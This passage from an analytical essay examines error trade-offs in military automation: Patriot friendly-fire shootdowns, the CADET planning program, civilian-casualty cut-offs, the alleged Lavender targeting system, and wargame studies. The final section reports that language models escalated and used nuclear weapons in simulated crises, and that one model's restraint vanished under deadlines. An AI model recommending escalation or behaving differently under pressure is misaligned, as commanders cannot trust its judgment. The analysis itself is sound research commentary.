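| Friendly aircraft misidentified, broad criteria | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Friendly aircraft misidentified, tight criteria | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Tightening the criteria saves about 3.7 friendly aircraft in either war. In the heavy attack, it also lets 369 more missiles through, so it is right only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least 100 times as bad as missing a missile. In Iraq, it lets through less than one more missile, so it is right even if shooting down a friendly aircraft is only a quarter as bad as missing a missile. A designer who expected the heavy attack could sensibly choose the broad criteria, but that choice would be wrong in Iraq for almost anyone.

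Even a very reliable classifier would have made mistakes in Iraq. The board points out that the coalition's roughly 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If each unit had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false targets.

The balance was even worse for the rule that misidentified the Tornado, because the nine missiles in the board's ratio were ballistic. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives Central Command's list of the weapons Iraq had launched at coalition forces and Kuwait, and the list includes no anti-radiation missiles. The Patriot crew could not have known that in advance. The same article reports that Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.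 So for ballistic missiles, the procedure did take into account how much harm not firing would cause.

Designers can easily overlook how rare attacks are when they apply a cut-off to a signal instead of its cause. *Signal Knowledge Graph* (Simmons and Vasa, 2022) gives sample code for a burglar alarm that sounds when a microphone detects breaking glass with more than 95% confidence. An improved version allows for innocent causes, such as an employee dropping a tray, and sounds when the probability of an attack is above 50%. This version accounts for the rarity of attacks, but its 50% threshold assumes that a false alarm is as bad as a missed attack, which few security guards would accept.

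### Firing by default

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The mode therefore determines what happens when an operator is distracted or unsure. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley notes that people would tolerate very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are more likely and harder to justify.

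When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army told units not to use its automatic mode. The Army began to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot units used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that such engagements are too fast and complicated for people to control directly.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired again, so they had units put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But the standby setting was all that had been preventing a launch, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready and destroyed the F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles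 Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the aircraft for a missile.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley disagreed, arguing that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley noted that a series of tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but that the operators' training never included this information. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had faded.

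The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That would probably have saved the F/A-18, since nobody had intended to fire when the launchers came to ready. It would less clearly have saved the Tornado, whose crew died after people decided to fire. An operator who trusts the computer's classification and follows the same rule will make the same trade-off. More human control could also weaken Patriot's defense against missiles. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage.

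In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Automatic classification may have played no part. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible.

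### CADET and the commander's sketch

Other military programs of the period planned operations instead of firing weapons. One was CADET, which the US Army funded from 1996 to help the staff of a brigade or division. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, an online reissue of work from the early 2000s, describe how it turned a commander's sketch into a battle plan. The sketch contained between 2 and 20 broad tasks, such as seizing a hill. CADET expanded them as follows:

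1. It picked the task with the highest priority and applied a rule that broke it down into smaller tasks.
2. Other rules added the enemy's probable reaction and a response to it. If one unit had to pass through another's lines, for example, CADET assumed that enemy artillery would fire on it, and added tasks to locate that artillery and fire back.
3. It chose routes, estimated losses and supplies, and assigned units and times.
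4. It repeated the process, adding 10 to 20 tasks at a time, until the plan was complete.

The result could have 500 tasks, and a laptop produced it in about 20 seconds.

Several of these steps imply value judgments. The routing method favoured paths with "low threat and high accessibility", so it needed a rule for how much danger to accept in return for easier movement. The priorities determined which task got a scarce unit first. Kott and colleagues' description gives high priority to minefields that support the main attack. Their printed algorithm, however, gives high priority to any minefield laid by the division's own artillery and only medium priority to other minefields that support the main attack, so an officer who read the description would misunderstand which came first.

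Planners also had to choose which enemy actions to plan for. Army procedure tests a plan against the enemy's most likely course of action, the most dangerous one, or both. Suppose holding back a reserve slows an attack and causes 20 extra casualties, but prevents 150 if the enemy counterattacks (invented figures). The reserve reduces expected casualties if the chance of a counterattack is above about 13%. A staff that planned only for the most likely case would hold back no reserve even if that chance were 40%. If it planned only for the most dangerous case, it would hold one back even at 2%.

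CADET estimated losses on both sides but left the largest trade-off, how many casualties an objective was worth, to its users. If a plan broke a constraint, for instance because a unit would run out of ammunition or attack a stronger enemy, CADET completed the plan anyway and highlighted the problem. Kott and colleagues imagine a user replying, "I am willing to accept this risk in this particular situation". TATR and BATTLE, the targeting programs of the 1980s, ranked or allocated attacks by a measure of their value, whereas CADET's users could see the expected losses and judge them case by case. But the published inputs and loss calculations cover only the two forces, so users would have had to remember to consider civilians along a route without being prompted.

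Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, note that coalition partners can have different doctrines and rules of engagement. A plan that assigns an artillery task to whichever unit is in range could give it to a country whose rules forbid that strike.

The researchers compared CADET with human planners on five brigade attacks from Army exercises, for which officers had already written plans by hand. CADET planned the same attacks, and a retired officer then changed 2% or 3% of the entries in its plans. Nine judges, most of them serving officers, each graded four plans without knowing whether officers or CADET had produced them. The researchers also disguised half of the plans, for example by adding spelling mistakes to CADET's, in case the judges were biased against computers.

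On a scale where 5 meant typical quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the officers' plans 4.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, not counting the time to enter the sketch, compared with an estimated 16 for the officers'. The time saving is convincing, but the evidence of equal quality is weaker. Nine judges graded four plans each, for only 36 evaluations, and the grades had a standard deviation of about 2. If half of the evaluations were of CADET's plans, the result is compatible with a true difference of one point in either direction.

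The judges graded whether a plan was correct and feasible, whether it was complete, and how it compared with current Army practice. None of the three grades measured casualties. Two plans that took the same hill could earn the same grades even if one led to twice as many deaths, unless a judge chose to count deaths under one of the three.

Users could go through CADET's plan a few tasks at a time and intervene, but Kott and colleagues found that they typically did so only a few times before they became confident in its conclusions and let it produce the whole plan at once. They could still edit the result, but they had come closer to trusting CADET the way the Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust their system.

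### Casualty cut-off values

US targeting procedure has sometimes included an explicit casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Political leaders or senior commanders set this number for a campaign. Staff estimate the civilian deaths from each proposed strike, based on factors such as the weapon, the building and the time of day, and refer the strike to the higher authority if the estimate is above the cut-off.

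During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians required approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. The threshold therefore determined who made the decision, not how many civilian deaths the United States would accept, although it may also have discouraged commanders from proposing some strikes.

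Lawyers object to treating such a number as a test of whether a strike is lawful. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and a cut-off ignores the military advantage. With a cut-off of 30, a strike expected to kill five civilians to destroy an empty truck needs no higher approval but may well be unlawful. A strike expected to kill 40 to stop an imminent attack on a city needs approval but may be lawful. A program that approved every strike below the cut-off would be using a rule about who must approve a strike to decide whether the civilian deaths are acceptable.

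A cut-off also has the same limitation as the average number of people harmed on the hazardous cargo routes. A cut-off of 30 treats a strike that is certain to kill 20 civilians the same as one with a 10% chance of killing 200, because both would kill 20 on average.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call alleged that Israel's army had used much looser limits in Gaza. Citing six unnamed intelligence officers, they reported that the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking Hamas member identified by a program called Lavender. They also reported that officers relied on the program while knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The army also said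 it assesses each target individually and does not strike when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

If both alleged figures are correct, they have to be judged together, because accepting a 10 percent error rate raises the effective limit on civilian deaths per militant above the stated 15. In 100 strikes, up to 1,500 bystanders could die, along with 10 people wrongly identified as militants. Only 90 of the targets would be actual militants, so almost 17 civilians could die for each one.

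### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are now adopting newer forms of AI, and official documents sometimes state how to weigh the risks. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 directs staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned systems. This is an explicit value judgment about two kinds of error, although it gives no ratio and applies to very different uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for more caution with autonomous weapons. It calls their tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions an "upstream" design problem instead of an operator's problem, and recommends that the military certify such systems before awarding a contract. Patriot supports the point about design, since its designers had set the criteria years before any crew had to decide within a minute.

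Researchers have tested what language models recommend in imaginary crises, where nobody has written down a cut-off. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models each controlled eight fictional countries, and all five tended to escalate. The researchers measured escalation by scoring each type of action, with 4 for posturing and 60 for using nuclear weapons, so one nuclear strike counted as much as 15 acts of posturing. Someone who considered a strike thousands of times as serious as posturing might rank the models differently, because a single rare strike would then outweigh everything else a model did.

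In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven language models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation more readily than others, and the models often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A difference between countries could reflect a lower estimate of the chance that force will work for one of them, or less weight on the consequences for another. As with the clinic's fever rule, we can't tell which from the recommendations alone.

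Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, reported in early 2026 on 21 simulated nuclear crises between pairs of models. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. One model was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when there was a deadline, so its restraint did not reflect a fixed aversion to nuclear war. A model may be less cautious in a game than in a real war, or may imitate the fiction and strategic writing it learned from. The results are a reason not to assume that a model shares a commander's priorities, but they do not establish what a military system would recommend in a real crisis.

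A more informative test would state the probabilities, as in the antibiotics example. If a language model began to recommend a first strike when the stated chance of an imminent enemy attack reached 30%, that threshold would imply that the harm of starting a needless war is 0.43 times the benefit of forestalling a real attack. A commander could accept or reject that ratio before using the model, and could check whether it changed when the scenario included a deadline or a different country.
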